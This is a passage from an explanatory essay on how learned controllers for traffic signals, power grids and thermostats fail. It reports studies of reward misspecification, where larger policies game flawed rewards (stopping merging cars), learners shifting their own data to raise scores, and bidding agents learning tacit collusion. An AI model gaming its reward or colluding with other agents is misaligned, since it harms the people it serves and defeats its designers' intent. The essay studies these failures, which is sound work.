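The first term is the main road's loss divided by the n cars that caused it. The second is the average time those cars wait for the nth to arrive. The two roads together carry 161 cars for each one on the side street, so dividing by 161 gives the average delay.

| Cars needed to change the light | Average delay per car | Average wait of the first side-street car |
|---|---|---|
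| 1 | 5.0 s | Almost none |
| 2 | 3.1 s | 3 min 20 s |
| 3 | 2.9 s | 6 min 40 s |
| 4 | 3.1 s | 10 min |

The controller therefore settles on three. Because arrivals are random, about one in five of the drivers who arrive first will wait more than ten minutes, although the city's dashboard shows an excellent average of 2.9 seconds.

This reward does not count pedestrians. They can cross the main road only when the side street has a green light, about once every ten minutes, so someone who arrives at a random time waits nearly seven minutes on average. Counting them only partly solves the problem. If 60 pedestrians an hour want to cross and each counts as much as a car, the best rule is to give the side street a green light once six cars or pedestrians have arrived, and the first to arrive still waits almost four minutes.

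The average is also a problem because it counts a driver's six-hundredth second of waiting the same as the first. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) used a penalty that can grow with each additional second. For each car that has waited d seconds, the next reward falls by 1 + α(2d − 1). The odd numbers from 1 to 2w − 1 add up to w², so the total penalty for a car that waits w seconds is w + αw². Raeis and Leon-Garcia trained one simulated controller with α = 0 and another with α = 2, and the one with α = 2 had much lower worst-case waits.

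In the example above, even α = 0.01 is enough to make the light change for the first car. The average delay then rises from 2.9 seconds to 5.0. Whether that increase is worth accepting depends on how the designers weigh one driver's long wait against many short ones, so more traffic data could not have settled the question.

### Flawed objectives in simulation and on real streets

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts these errors into three types. A misweighted reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. The heating reward described earlier would be misweighted if λ, the weight on comfort, were so small that the controller let the house go cold whenever energy was expensive. An ontological error rewards a different quantity from the one that matters, such as average speed instead of journey time. A scope error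 measures the right quantity in too few places. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, for instance, the controller may push congestion onto local streets.

They tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks, using policies of different sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In one task, the policy drove some of the cars joining a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. Small policies let their cars merge. Larger ones stopped them on the ramp, because that kept the many cars already on the highway from having to slow down. This raised both average speed and average journey time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same behaviour in a similar simulation, where a car stops on the ramp indefinitely and blocks everyone behind it.

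Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm. With the other five, performance on the true objective fell as the policies grew more capable, and in four of the five it fell abruptly at a certain size. A vendor who installs a larger model with the same reward therefore cannot rely on the smaller model's good record. Pan and colleagues also found, in an Atari game, that longer training on a flawed reward first improved the true score and then reduced it. A controller that keeps learning from a flawed reward could therefore pass its acceptance tests and then get worse.

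Starvation also appears in simulations of more realistic road networks. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) modelled 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where robot vehicles decided when to go instead of following signals. With 90 per cent robot vehicles, an earlier learned controller with no fairness term cut the average wait from 7.1 seconds under ordinary signals to about 5.5. But on one approach, the average wait stayed above a minute for 375 consecutive seconds of the 500 measured.

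Islam and Li added a penalty for uneven queues and advance warnings of possible conflicts. The longest period of starvation fell to 140 seconds and the average wait to 3.7, so in this case making the controller fairer did not make it less efficient. The unfairness did not originate with learning, because the ordinary signals starved one approach for the full 500 seconds.

Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* that most learned signal controllers optimise for vehicles, which often leaves pedestrians out. They trained a single policy for eight signals on a real street, using measured demand from both pedestrians and drivers. In their experiments, the policy cut pedestrians' average wait by up to 67 per cent compared with fixed-time signals.

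The evidence from real streets comes from adaptive signals, which optimise their timings without necessarily learning. Surtrac, a system in Pittsburgh, recalculates its timings every second, and its pilot cut vehicle waiting by 40 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. But pedestrians and cyclists waited longer at corners. Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* attributes the longer waits to data collection that relied mainly on cameras pointed at vehicles. The operators responded quickly to complaints, according to Mobility Lab, a transport research group.

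*Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) compared eight main roads before and after the state installed adaptive signals. Travel times on the main roads fell by 9.4 per cent on average, while queues on the side streets grew by 17 per cent. About as many cars got out of the side streets as before. Traffic became worse on one of the eight roads, and the system there was removed.

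Longer side-street queues are a departure from design intent only if the agencies didn't want them, and some would accept them as a trade-off. Evaluations elsewhere in the United States have found more mixed effects, with some side-street queues shrinking. The Pittsburgh case is a clearer departure, since nobody intended to strand pedestrians. A learned controller with the same cameras and objective would overlook pedestrians in the same way.

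### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in a video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. In training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same score.

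A heating controller might be trained with a reward for keeping occupied rooms warm. If people were in the building only from nine to five on weekdays during training, the controller may learn to heat during those hours and ignore the occupancy sensor. If the building later switches from daytime office use to evening classes, a controller that learned this policy would heat empty rooms during the day and leave the classes unheated.

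In the test described earlier, this failure looks like a change in the world, because the reward favours the right behaviour and the approved copy does well only in the old conditions. But here the policy still does something competently. It reaches 21 °C at nine every morning, whereas a policy that could not cope with the new conditions would let the temperature drift. The repair also differs, because more data of the same kind would leave the ambiguity in place. Engineers have to include cases in which the intended goal and its stand-in require different behaviour, such as a full building on a Saturday. The well-known demonstrations come from games and other research settings, and it is unclear how often this happens in working buildings or grids.

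### When the world moves away from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it now operates in. Here, x is what the controller measures and does, and y is what the plant does next. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same action in the same situation has a different result.

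Both kinds of shift can occur in the heated tank from the previous section, where b = 0.2 set the effect of the heating power. Covariate shift occurs if the operators start running the tank much hotter than before, so that the controller receives temperatures missing from its data, although the tank's equation still holds. Concept shift occurs if scale builds up on the heating element and b falls to 0.1. Every reading may still resemble those in the data, but the same power now warms the tank half as much.

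Software can detect covariate shift by comparing new measurements with old ones. Concept shift is harder to detect because it shows up only when the plant responds differently than predicted, after the controller has acted. The controller also causes some shifts itself, because its actions change the data it later receives.

A controller trained in a simulator meets different conditions as soon as it is deployed, because the simulator differs from the real network in ways that engineers may not know. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) point out in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* that engineers cannot take a national grid out of service to find out. They also have the least data on the rare events that matter most.

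Viebahn and colleagues review early measurements from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests that the French grid operator RTE launched with partners. Contestants submitted controllers that had to keep a simulated grid running. One contest introduced a deliberate distribution shift by testing the controllers on mixes of energy sources that were absent from training. Another disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. As of 2022, even the best entries failed in more than 30 per cent of the test scenarios.

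A newer experiment on the same simulation platform gives some idea of how a learned policy copes with sudden outages. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) trained controllers to reroute power by switching lines and reconnecting equipment within substations. They tested each controller on five unseen week-long episodes, divided into five-minute steps. On a small grid with 14 substations, a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, kept the power on for an average of 1,679 of the 2,017 steps, or almost six days. On a much larger grid, where a simulated opponent could disconnect up to three lines at a time, it lasted 113 steps, or less than ten hours.

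Dogoulis and Cordy then added a second network that predicts how heavily each possible action would load the lines and narrows the choice to the 512 actions with the lowest predicted risk. With this network, the controller lasted 435 steps, about a day and a half. A specialised system that was adapted from a contest winner and combines learning with engineers' rules lasted 718 steps.

These figures do not isolate the effect of distribution shift. The test episodes were new, but the grids were the ones used in training. The larger grid also had 73,357 possible actions, compared with 209 on the small one, plus scheduled maintenance and more variable wind and solar power. The experiment shows that success on a small, calm grid is weak evidence of success on a large one under attack.

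Controllers need to be tested separately on grid layouts they were not trained on. In 2025, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova compared kinds of neural network on such layouts. Graph neural networks, which process a grid as a set of connected points, performed better than ordinary fully connected networks. Network design can therefore reduce the problem, although this test was also a simulation.

In his HSToday column *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey imagines a grid model that, during an unprecedented heatwave, calculates that cutting off a region is optimal and sets off cascading failures. The scenario is reasonable for engineers to test, but Bailey cites no case in which it has happened.

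### When new learning displaces old

The obvious answer to a changed world is to let the controller keep learning, but what it learns about today's conditions can damage what it knew about others. Consider a voltage controller that raises the voltage by

w₁ + w₂·z

steps, where z is 1 in winter and 0 in summer. The right answers are two steps in winter and one in summer, so training sets both weights to 1. Then new air conditioners raise the summer requirement to three steps. The controller learns throughout the summer, while z is 0, so only w₁ can change, and it rises to 3. When winter returns, the controller raises the voltage by four steps when two would still be right. Nothing about winter has changed, and the controller received no winter data that could have misled it.

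Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when they are trained on something new, because they use the same weights for many situations. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after training a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network rapidly forgot how to add one as it learned to add two.

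One remedy, called rehearsal, is to mix old cases into the new training. In the voltage example, a few winter records would steer the weights to 3 and −1, which are right in both seasons. The University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces* describes how a group led by the computer scientist Eric Veith uses rehearsal in a system meant to operate power grids. The group converts the learned policy into a decision tree, a list of explicit rules showing which sensor readings lead to which actions. As the system learns, it compares its new decisions with the rules in earlier trees. If they disagree, it can retrain on the old data.

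The comparison gives engineers something they can read, which is rare for a neural network. But when the controller departs from an old rule, it may have forgotten the rule, or a concept shift may have made the rule wrong. In the second case, rehearsing the old cases would train the controller to give an outdated answer. Someone or something still has to decide which old cases remain valid.

Long training can also make a network less able to learn, an effect called loss of plasticity. Some of its units stop responding to any input, and others come to duplicate one another. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. They saw a similar decline in a simulated walking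 robot when they kept changing the friction of the floor. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals largely prevented the loss.

In 2025 Hongyao Tang and colleagues linked loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning to "churn", in which each update also changes the network's outputs for situations not in the data used for that update. Reducing churn helped their agents keep learning across several sets of games and simulated control tasks. Forgetting and loss of plasticity may therefore be closely related, since both involve updates that change more of the network's behaviour than they should.

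As far as is known, no one has published measurements of either effect in a working grid, signal or building controller. That is unsurprising if most deployed models are frozen between releases. A vendor that retrains its model from scratch on all its data largely avoids both problems, which matter most for controllers that keep updating the same neural network for months or years.

### Frozen or updated

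A model that is never updated becomes less accurate as households buy electric cars, a city closes a road or a utility connects a solar park. If engineers let the model update itself, it may lose what it learned earlier, exploit a flaw in its reward or change in some way they did not test for. Neither choice is safe by default, and the case for adaptation is serious.

Veith argues that modern grids contain so many influences unknown to their builders that nobody can write software "prepared for every eventuality". He points to the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, when power stations disconnected one after another and generation collapsed within seconds. Control-room staff cannot work out a new strategy in that time. His group trains its controller against an attacker, a second agent that tries to destabilise a simulated grid, for example by imitating cyberattacks, extreme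 weather or thousands of home devices switching on together. The group once gave the attacker a real pattern of many residents on a Vienna street charging their cars at the same time. The attacker soon learned to use the pattern against the grid, and the controller had to find a defence.

A trial at the Dutch grid operator TenneT supports the claim that there are more possibilities than people can list. Viebahn and colleagues describe a part of the Dutch grid where new solar parks were expected to overload the lines. Even with control of only seven substations, there were about 200 ways to reconfigure one of them and about 600,000 ways to reconfigure three. A program that picked the best single change at each moment could not clear every overload. In simulation, a learned policy cleared them all with two or three changes.

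These are strong arguments for learning a policy instead of writing one by hand, but weaker arguments for letting it keep learning in service. A cascading failure that lasts seconds leaves no time to retrain. A policy trained against thousands of simulated attacks and then frozen can respond just as quickly as one that keeps learning, and engineers can test that exact policy beforehand. Continued learning is better suited to slower changes, such as the spread of electric cars, which may create patterns of demand that the simulator didn't include. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has proposed adjusting the settings of many grid controllers online as conditions change, with learned safety constraints, but its project description gives no results.

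Periodic retraining lies between the two, and a rough calculation shows what determines the best interval. Suppose a stale model costs c more per month with each month since its last release, and each release costs K in testing and in the faults that testing misses. With a release every T months, the average monthly cost is

c·T/2 + K/T

which is lowest at T = √(2K/c). A city that changes four times as fast should retrain twice as often. A utility that cuts the cost and risk of each release to a quarter can also afford to release twice as often. Online learning reduces T to minutes, which makes sense only if K is tiny for every update. Nobody can test each update by hand at that pace, so the safety has to come from automatic limits on what the controller may do.

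Adaptive controllers still need maintenance. Staff in Florida told Elefteriadou and colleagues that adaptive traffic signals needed software updates, at least five days of training, and regular checks of cameras and detectors. Veith's group considers tests on a real power grid hardly feasible at present and is discussing other uses for its system, such as crisis prevention.

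## How controllers change their own data and affect one another

A controller's actions affect the data it later learns from. A traffic signal that gives a side street little green time will record fewer cars there, partly because drivers have learned to avoid it. The earlier calculation of the best retraining interval was based on the assumption that the model causes none of the changes it must adapt to. When it does cause some of them, retraining more often may not help. Each controller's actions also change the conditions that other controllers learn from.

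### An app that moves the traffic it predicts

In an invented example, 1,000 drivers go to work each morning by one of two equal roads. A road that carries x cars takes 20 + 0.02x minutes. Without advice, the drivers split evenly and everyone's journey takes 30 minutes. A route-guidance app retrains every night on that morning's times and forecasts the same times for the next day. Starting from the even split, the app moves g drivers off the slower road for every minute by which it was slower.

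One morning, chance puts 550 cars on road A and 450 on road B, so A takes 31 minutes and B takes 29. Let d be the imbalance, the cars on A minus the cars on B. The times differ by 0.02d minutes, so the app moves 0.02·g·d drivers, and each driver who moves changes the imbalance by two. The next morning's imbalance is therefore

next d = −0.04g·d

The size of g depends on how many people use the app. If each minute of difference leads 4 per cent of users to change roads, g is 10 with 250 users and 30 with 750.

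| Morning | Cars on A and B, 250 users (g = 10) | Cars on A and B, 750 users (g = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 and 450 | 550 and 450 |
| 1 | 480 and 520 | 440 and 560 |
| 2 | 508 and 492 | 572 and 428 |
| 3 | 497 and 503 | 414 and 586 |
| 12 | 500 and 500 | 875 and 125 |

With 250 users, the imbalance changes sides each morning but shrinks by 60 per cent each time, and it is almost gone within a week. With 750 users, it grows by 20 per cent each morning. On the twelfth morning every user takes road A, and from then on they all switch roads every day. Their journey takes 37.5 minutes, while the 250 drivers without the app still average 30.

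The limit is g = 25, which the app reaches at 625 users. It can cross that limit just by gaining customers, without any change to its code or learning rule. Engineers who tested the app with 250 users would have been right to approve it for that number. During the rollout, they could have tracked the remaining margin by measuring how fast imbalances fade. With 500 users, an imbalance still dies out, but it shrinks by only a fifth each morning. Real drivers have more than two roads and don't all respond alike, which makes the limit harder to calculate.

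### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general condition for loops of this kind to settle. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and they give traffic forecasts as one example. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears while that model is in use. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss (the penalty for errors) on data that the previous model produced:

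next θ = the θ' that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ')], with data z drawn from D(θ)

Three numbers determine whether this settles.

- ε, the sensitivity, is the furthest the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. Distance here means the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a heap of earth.
- β, the smoothness, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.
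- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, at the least, around its lowest point. It is unrelated to the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning.

If two models are each retrained once, they end up at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. When ε < γ/β, that factor is below one, so repeated retraining converges on a single model from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it generates produces the same model.

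The app fits this description. Its one parameter θ is the forecast difference between the roads in minutes. If y is the actual difference and the loss is (y − θ)², then β and γ are both 2, and ε must be below 1. Raising the forecast by one minute changes the actual difference by 0.04g minutes, so ε = 0.04g and the condition is again g < 25.

Above the limit, retraining may still settle, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the assumptions fails, in some cases retraining never settles. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecast keeps alternating between 1 and 0. A traffic-jam warning that every driver obeys would work like this, because drivers would avoid a road where a jam was predicted and fill one that was predicted to be clear.

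The condition is difficult to check for a real controller. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the operator does not know how the data respond to the model, so ε is unknown beforehand. A neural network's loss also usually lacks the curvature that γ requires, at least as a function of the network's weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of the network's predictions, which makes sense because drivers respond to the forecast and never see the weights. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still lists all three assumptions as necessary for the original guarantee. It adds that even then the model reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop once the updates are small enough.

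Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining settles for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the app based its forecast on the average of the last two mornings, the limit would double to g = 50. With all 1,000 drivers using the app, g would be 40, so the forecasts would still settle.

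A model that has stopped changing may still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs an example in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all possible models when each is judged on the data it produces. This happens when ε is more than half of γ/β. If ε is also below γ/β, retraining reliably leads to that model. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss changes only gradually with the data and ε is small compared with γ, so the danger is greatest when the controller strongly influences its surroundings. An operator who sees a model stop changing therefore knows only that it fits the data it generates. A signal controller that predicts few pedestrians, gives them few chances to cross and so drives them to other streets would look stable.

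### Learners that gain by shifting their own data

A controller can change its own data as a side effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learner will start changing its data because doing so raises its score. Consider a program that forecasts a district's electricity demand and also decides when electric heaters run. It can improve its accuracy by forecasting better, or by running the heaters at times that make demand easier to forecast. The score rewards both methods, although the designers wanted only the first.

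Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduces the present reward by half a point and adds a full point to the next step's reward. They set the agents to maximise only the present reward, so an agent that works as intended should always defect. Agents trained with plain learning algorithms did so. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate earned higher scores by the next comparison, so the method selected for them, even though each copy was set to maximise only its present reward.

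Even without selection among copies, Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the test in three of five runs and cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it credited cooperation with rewards that its previous cooperation had earned.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the small tests but not in the news service.

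These were toy environments, and nobody is known to have observed the effect in a grid or a road network. But a vendor that field-tests several versions of a demand-response program and keeps the one that scores best is selecting in a similar way. This could favour a version that shifts the data it receives, even if none of them is updated while in service.

### Identical settings in thousands of homes

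If two rival apps each had 400 users on the invented roads, each would have g = 16 and would be stable on its own. Together they would have g = 32, which is over the limit, and neither company could find the fault by testing its own app.

Devices with the same settings can act in unison even if they don't learn or respond to one another. For example, a rule once required German solar inverters to disconnect at the same grid frequency, 50.2 hertz. Power engineers normally rely on appliances running at different times. Suppose a town has 10,000 heat pumps that draw 5 kilowatts each and run 40 per cent of the time. If their running times are independent, they draw about 20 megawatts together. If every thermostat lowers the temperature at night and starts reheating at six, the pumps all run at once and draw 50 megawatts.

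Two Cornell University researchers, Lee and Zhang, found signs of this in data volunteered by owners of Ecobee smart thermostats. In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), they reported an average morning peak in heating demand 40 per cent higher than earlier estimates. According to Utility Dive, they attributed it to heating systems warming homes back up after thermostats had automatically lowered the temperature overnight, which the earlier studies had not taken into account. They did not compare this peak with demand from the same homes under manual control, and people who buy a smart thermostat and share its data may not be typical. Zhang said the peak was not yet a problem for the grid because few homes had heat pumps, but would become one as more homes switched to electric heating.

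Devices can also stay synchronised after the event that synchronised them. When a utility sends thousands of thermostats the same small temperature change, many switch on or off at once. They tend to switch together again in the next cycle because similar homes warm and cool at similar rates. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013) describe the resulting swings in total demand in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*. Synchronisation may not require a shared command. *Large Electric Load Fluctuations in Energy-Efficient Buildings* reports that a large share of electric heaters in efficient buildings can come to switch on and off together under the same weather.

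Prices can produce the same effect if every device responds to them. Parkinson and Wang (2011), in *Comfort-constrained distributed heat pump management*, note that earlier work found stability problems in how thermostats respond to changing prices. Automation may strengthen the response, since studies cited by Blonz (2025) found that automated thermostats can make households more responsive to time-varying prices. Suppliers want a strong response, but it also brings the system closer to its limit, as a larger g does in the route example.

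### Why simultaneous learners may never settle

When several controllers learn at once, each is trying to adapt to others that are themselves changing. Suppose home batteries learn to charge in the cheaper of two hours, while a supplier's pricing program learns to raise the price in whichever hour the batteries prefer. Let x be how far the batteries lean towards the first hour and y how far the price does. At each update

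next x = x − 0.1y, next y = y + 0.1x

Each rule makes sense if the other side does not change. Together they make x² + y² grow by 1 per cent with every update, so the pair spirals slowly away from the balanced point at x = y = 0. Each turn takes about 63 updates, and the swings double in size after about 139. Smaller steps would slow the growth but not stop it.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, proved more surprising results for a model close to the route-guidance example. Here the drivers themselves learn. Each driver has a probability of taking each of two roads and reduces it according to how congested that road was last time. If x is the share of drivers on the first road, then

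next x = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b)))

where b is the share at which the two roads are equally fast, and a rises in proportion to the total number of drivers and increases with their learning rate. Close to the balance point, each round multiplies any deviation by 1 − a·b(1 − b). The balance is therefore stable only while a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for two equal roads. If a is 10, the traffic alternates between the roads, with roughly 86 per cent of drivers on one and 14 per cent on the other. If the roads are unequal, enough demand always leads to chaos.

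However slowly the drivers learn, the system becomes unstable once demand is high enough. Slower learning raises that threshold, but a growing city could still reach it. Averages would also hide the instability. Chotibut and colleagues showed that each road's average flow over time stays exactly at the balanced value even in the chaotic cases, so a monthly report could show two evenly used roads while nearly everyone crowded onto one or the other each morning. In the worst case, drivers' total delay would be twice what it needed to be.

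In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) found a similar progression when several models predict the same outcome and also influence it. The models can reach a stable and optimal result if their updates are small, but larger updates can make them unstable and then chaotic. This result also comes from mathematics and simulation. It shows that chaos is possible among simple learners in simple settings, but not how often it would occur among controllers with different methods, delays and owners.

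### A simulated grid with more and more AI

The RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) examines how a whole grid is affected as more of its operators adopt AI. It adapts an existing model with two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators decide how much to take on behalf of their customers. Every operator's payoff includes a large penalty for any mismatch between total supply and total demand, so a mistake by one hurts all of them.

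At each step the model picks one operator at random. That operator may change its quantity unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. Operators do not learn, and they usually choose an option with a high payoff but occasionally a poor one. Those with AI can choose any possible quantity, while the others can choose only quantities near their current one.

Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 operators of each kind, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level. They measured the grid's overall welfare on a scale where the best results are close to zero. With one AI operator of each kind, welfare rose slowly towards the best level. With three, it rose faster and remained fairly steady. With six or more, it rose faster still, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a much lower level, around −4.5 million. In their reproduction of the original model, no run that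 settled at that level recovered.

Efficiency fell in the runs because of rare mistakes. If an operator with a narrow range of actions chooses badly, the error is small and the next operator can make up for it. An operator with the full range can make an error too large for the others to correct, and they may add mistakes of their own. Tapia and colleagues conclude that AI could make a grid less efficient if nothing limits its possible actions, a significant share of operators use it, and inefficient decisions have some chance of happening.

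Tapia and colleagues warn that they tested one algorithm in one implementation, and call their findings suggestive. They could not fully reproduce the results of the original model, which cannot represent an overloaded line or a cascading failure. RAND publishes working papers without formal peer review. The label "AI" is also an overstatement, since human operators with the same wide choice and the same rate of error would have caused the same fall. The fall did not appear when the researchers instead let AI make operators faster, more reliably connected or more likely to pick the best option.

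RAND's summary for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. The model does not represent such confusion, and the working paper suggests that the operators without AI helped steady the grid. The paper is better evidence for limiting how far any one operator can move at once than for a general danger from AI.

### Bidding agents and tacit collusion

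Controllers that learn at the same time can also settle on an outcome that benefits them and harms everyone else. One example is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without any agreement between them. In many electricity markets, generators offer power at stated prices and the market operator runs the cheapest combination that the lines can carry, so a program that makes these bids helps decide which power stations run.

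Suppose two generators each earn 10 a day at a high price. One could earn 16 for a day by undercutting the other, but if the other then cut its price too, both would earn 4 a day. The first generator would gain 6 on the first day and lose 6 on each later day that prices stayed low. If prices stay low for more than one day after the undercutting, a program that stores past prices and gives weight to future profit can learn that undercutting doesn't pay. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing algorithms in a simulated market could learn to keep prices high in this way, without communicating or being instructed to collude.

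Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether the same could happen with electricity. They simulated a small network with four generators and used reinforcement learning to train a bidding agent for each over 100,000 market rounds. Each agent saw its own output and profit and the price at every point in the network, but not its rivals' bids. They tested 18 markets, which differed in demand, the generators' costs and whether the lines had capacity limits. Prices were modestly above the competitive level when the lines had no limits, and much further above it when they did.

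High prices alone do not prove collusion. If a power line is full, a generator on the far side of it can charge more because nobody else can reach its customers. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore ran further tests on the three markets that looked most informative. They forced one agent to take the largest immediate profit and watched how the others reacted. In two of the markets, both with low demand, rivals cut their bids, which reduced the deviating agent's profit, and later returned to their earlier prices. In the third, rivals did not punish the agent in this way. In a separate test, the agents took turns making their most profitable immediate move. This generally lowered profits in the two low-demand markets but not in the third. The researchers concluded that the third market's high prices probably came from the limits of the network.

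The remaining test gave a less clear result. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the agents with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profit, which they expected to lower prices if the agents had been colluding. The punishments disappeared, but the bids did not fall consistently. The researchers counted the missing punishments as evidence of collusion, but acknowledged that network limits also helped keep prices up. Their method is also an imperfect model of real competitors because, during training, the part of the program that evaluated each agent's bids could use information about the whole market, which rival companies would not normally share.

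The paper describes its results as an alarm bell, not as conclusive. The experiment shows that bidding agents can learn to punish a competitor for lowering its prices, but not how much of the extra cost to customers comes from this punishment. It also used the same demand, costs and network in every round, while in a real market these vary constantly.

### Random delays, better prices and smaller moves

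The simplest way to stop devices acting together is to give each one a random delay. Cornell does this with the heat pumps in its graduate housing, and Zhang told Utility Dive that it helps to prevent large surges on the local network. But a delay of a few minutes does little to reduce a morning peak that lasts for hours. If the 10,000 heat pumps in the earlier example need two hours to reheat their homes and their starts are spread over 15 minutes, they will still all be running at once from 6:15 to 8:00. Spreading the starts evenly between 4:00 and 8:00 would cut the peak from 50 megawatts to about 35, but some homes would not be warm until 10:00. Zhang's own answer to the morning peak was much better insulation, which reduces the reheating each home needs.

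Devices that have already synchronized need something to desynchronize them. Bendtsen and Sridharan propose an algorithm that does this without central control or communication between the devices. They proved that it works for groups of identical devices, and in simulations it also damped the swings in mixed groups.

Electricity prices can be better designed to avoid prompting every device to act at once. A tariff with one cheap period encourages all the batteries and heaters to start when that period begins. A demand charge, which bills each customer for the highest power they draw, gives each controller a reason to spread out its own use. In simulations, *Optimal Thermostat Programming and Optimal Electricity Rates for Customers with Demand Charges* (2014) found that a high demand charge, together with optimised thermostats, cut peak demand by 29 per cent compared with a constant temperature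 setting. It also cautions that a moderate cut in the peak may not be worth a large increase in energy costs. A demand charge lowers each home's peak but does not stop the peaks of different homes from coinciding.

Prices in the simulated markets stayed closer to the competitive level when the network's lines had spare capacity, so spare capacity may be part of the remedy for bidding agents. Removing the agents' memory stopped the punishments but did not reliably lower the bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou leave changes to the market's rules for future research.

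Limits on actions work even when nobody knows how the controllers will interact. If the route-guidance app with 750 users could move no more than 50 drivers from the even split, the traffic would still swap sides every morning, but with only 550 cars on one side and 450 on the other. The average journey would take 30.1 minutes instead of 35.6. Such limits can also hold performance down considerably. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI operators to quantities near their current ones, the simulated grid settled at about −970,000. That was far better than the −4.5 million of the failed runs, but well short of the roughly −15,000 it reached with only one AI operator of each kind.

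This kind of limit has to apply jointly to all controllers that affect the same equipment. If two apps are each allowed to move 50 drivers, together they can move 100, so someone who can see both, such as the road authority, has to divide a shared limit between them.

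## Systems that rewrite their own code or structure

The controllers described so far change numbers inside a program that stays the same, so engineers can calculate their limits. For example, a cap of 15 kept the drifting gain safe because the program applied the cap at every step and raised the gain by a known formula. A system that can edit its own program can change the formula or delete the cap, and the engineers' calculation would then no longer apply to the running program.

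A small edit to a controller's code can also have a large effect. Raising a gain from 5.0 to 5.1 changes a control loop slightly, but changing one character of code can make the controller push in the wrong direction instead of correcting an error. A change to the learning rule may have no visible effect at first, because the controller behaves differently only after it has learned something under the new rule.

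### A circuit that evolved on a chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an automatic search to design a circuit on a real chip, as he reported in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, in which a string of bits sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a high output for one and a low output for the other.

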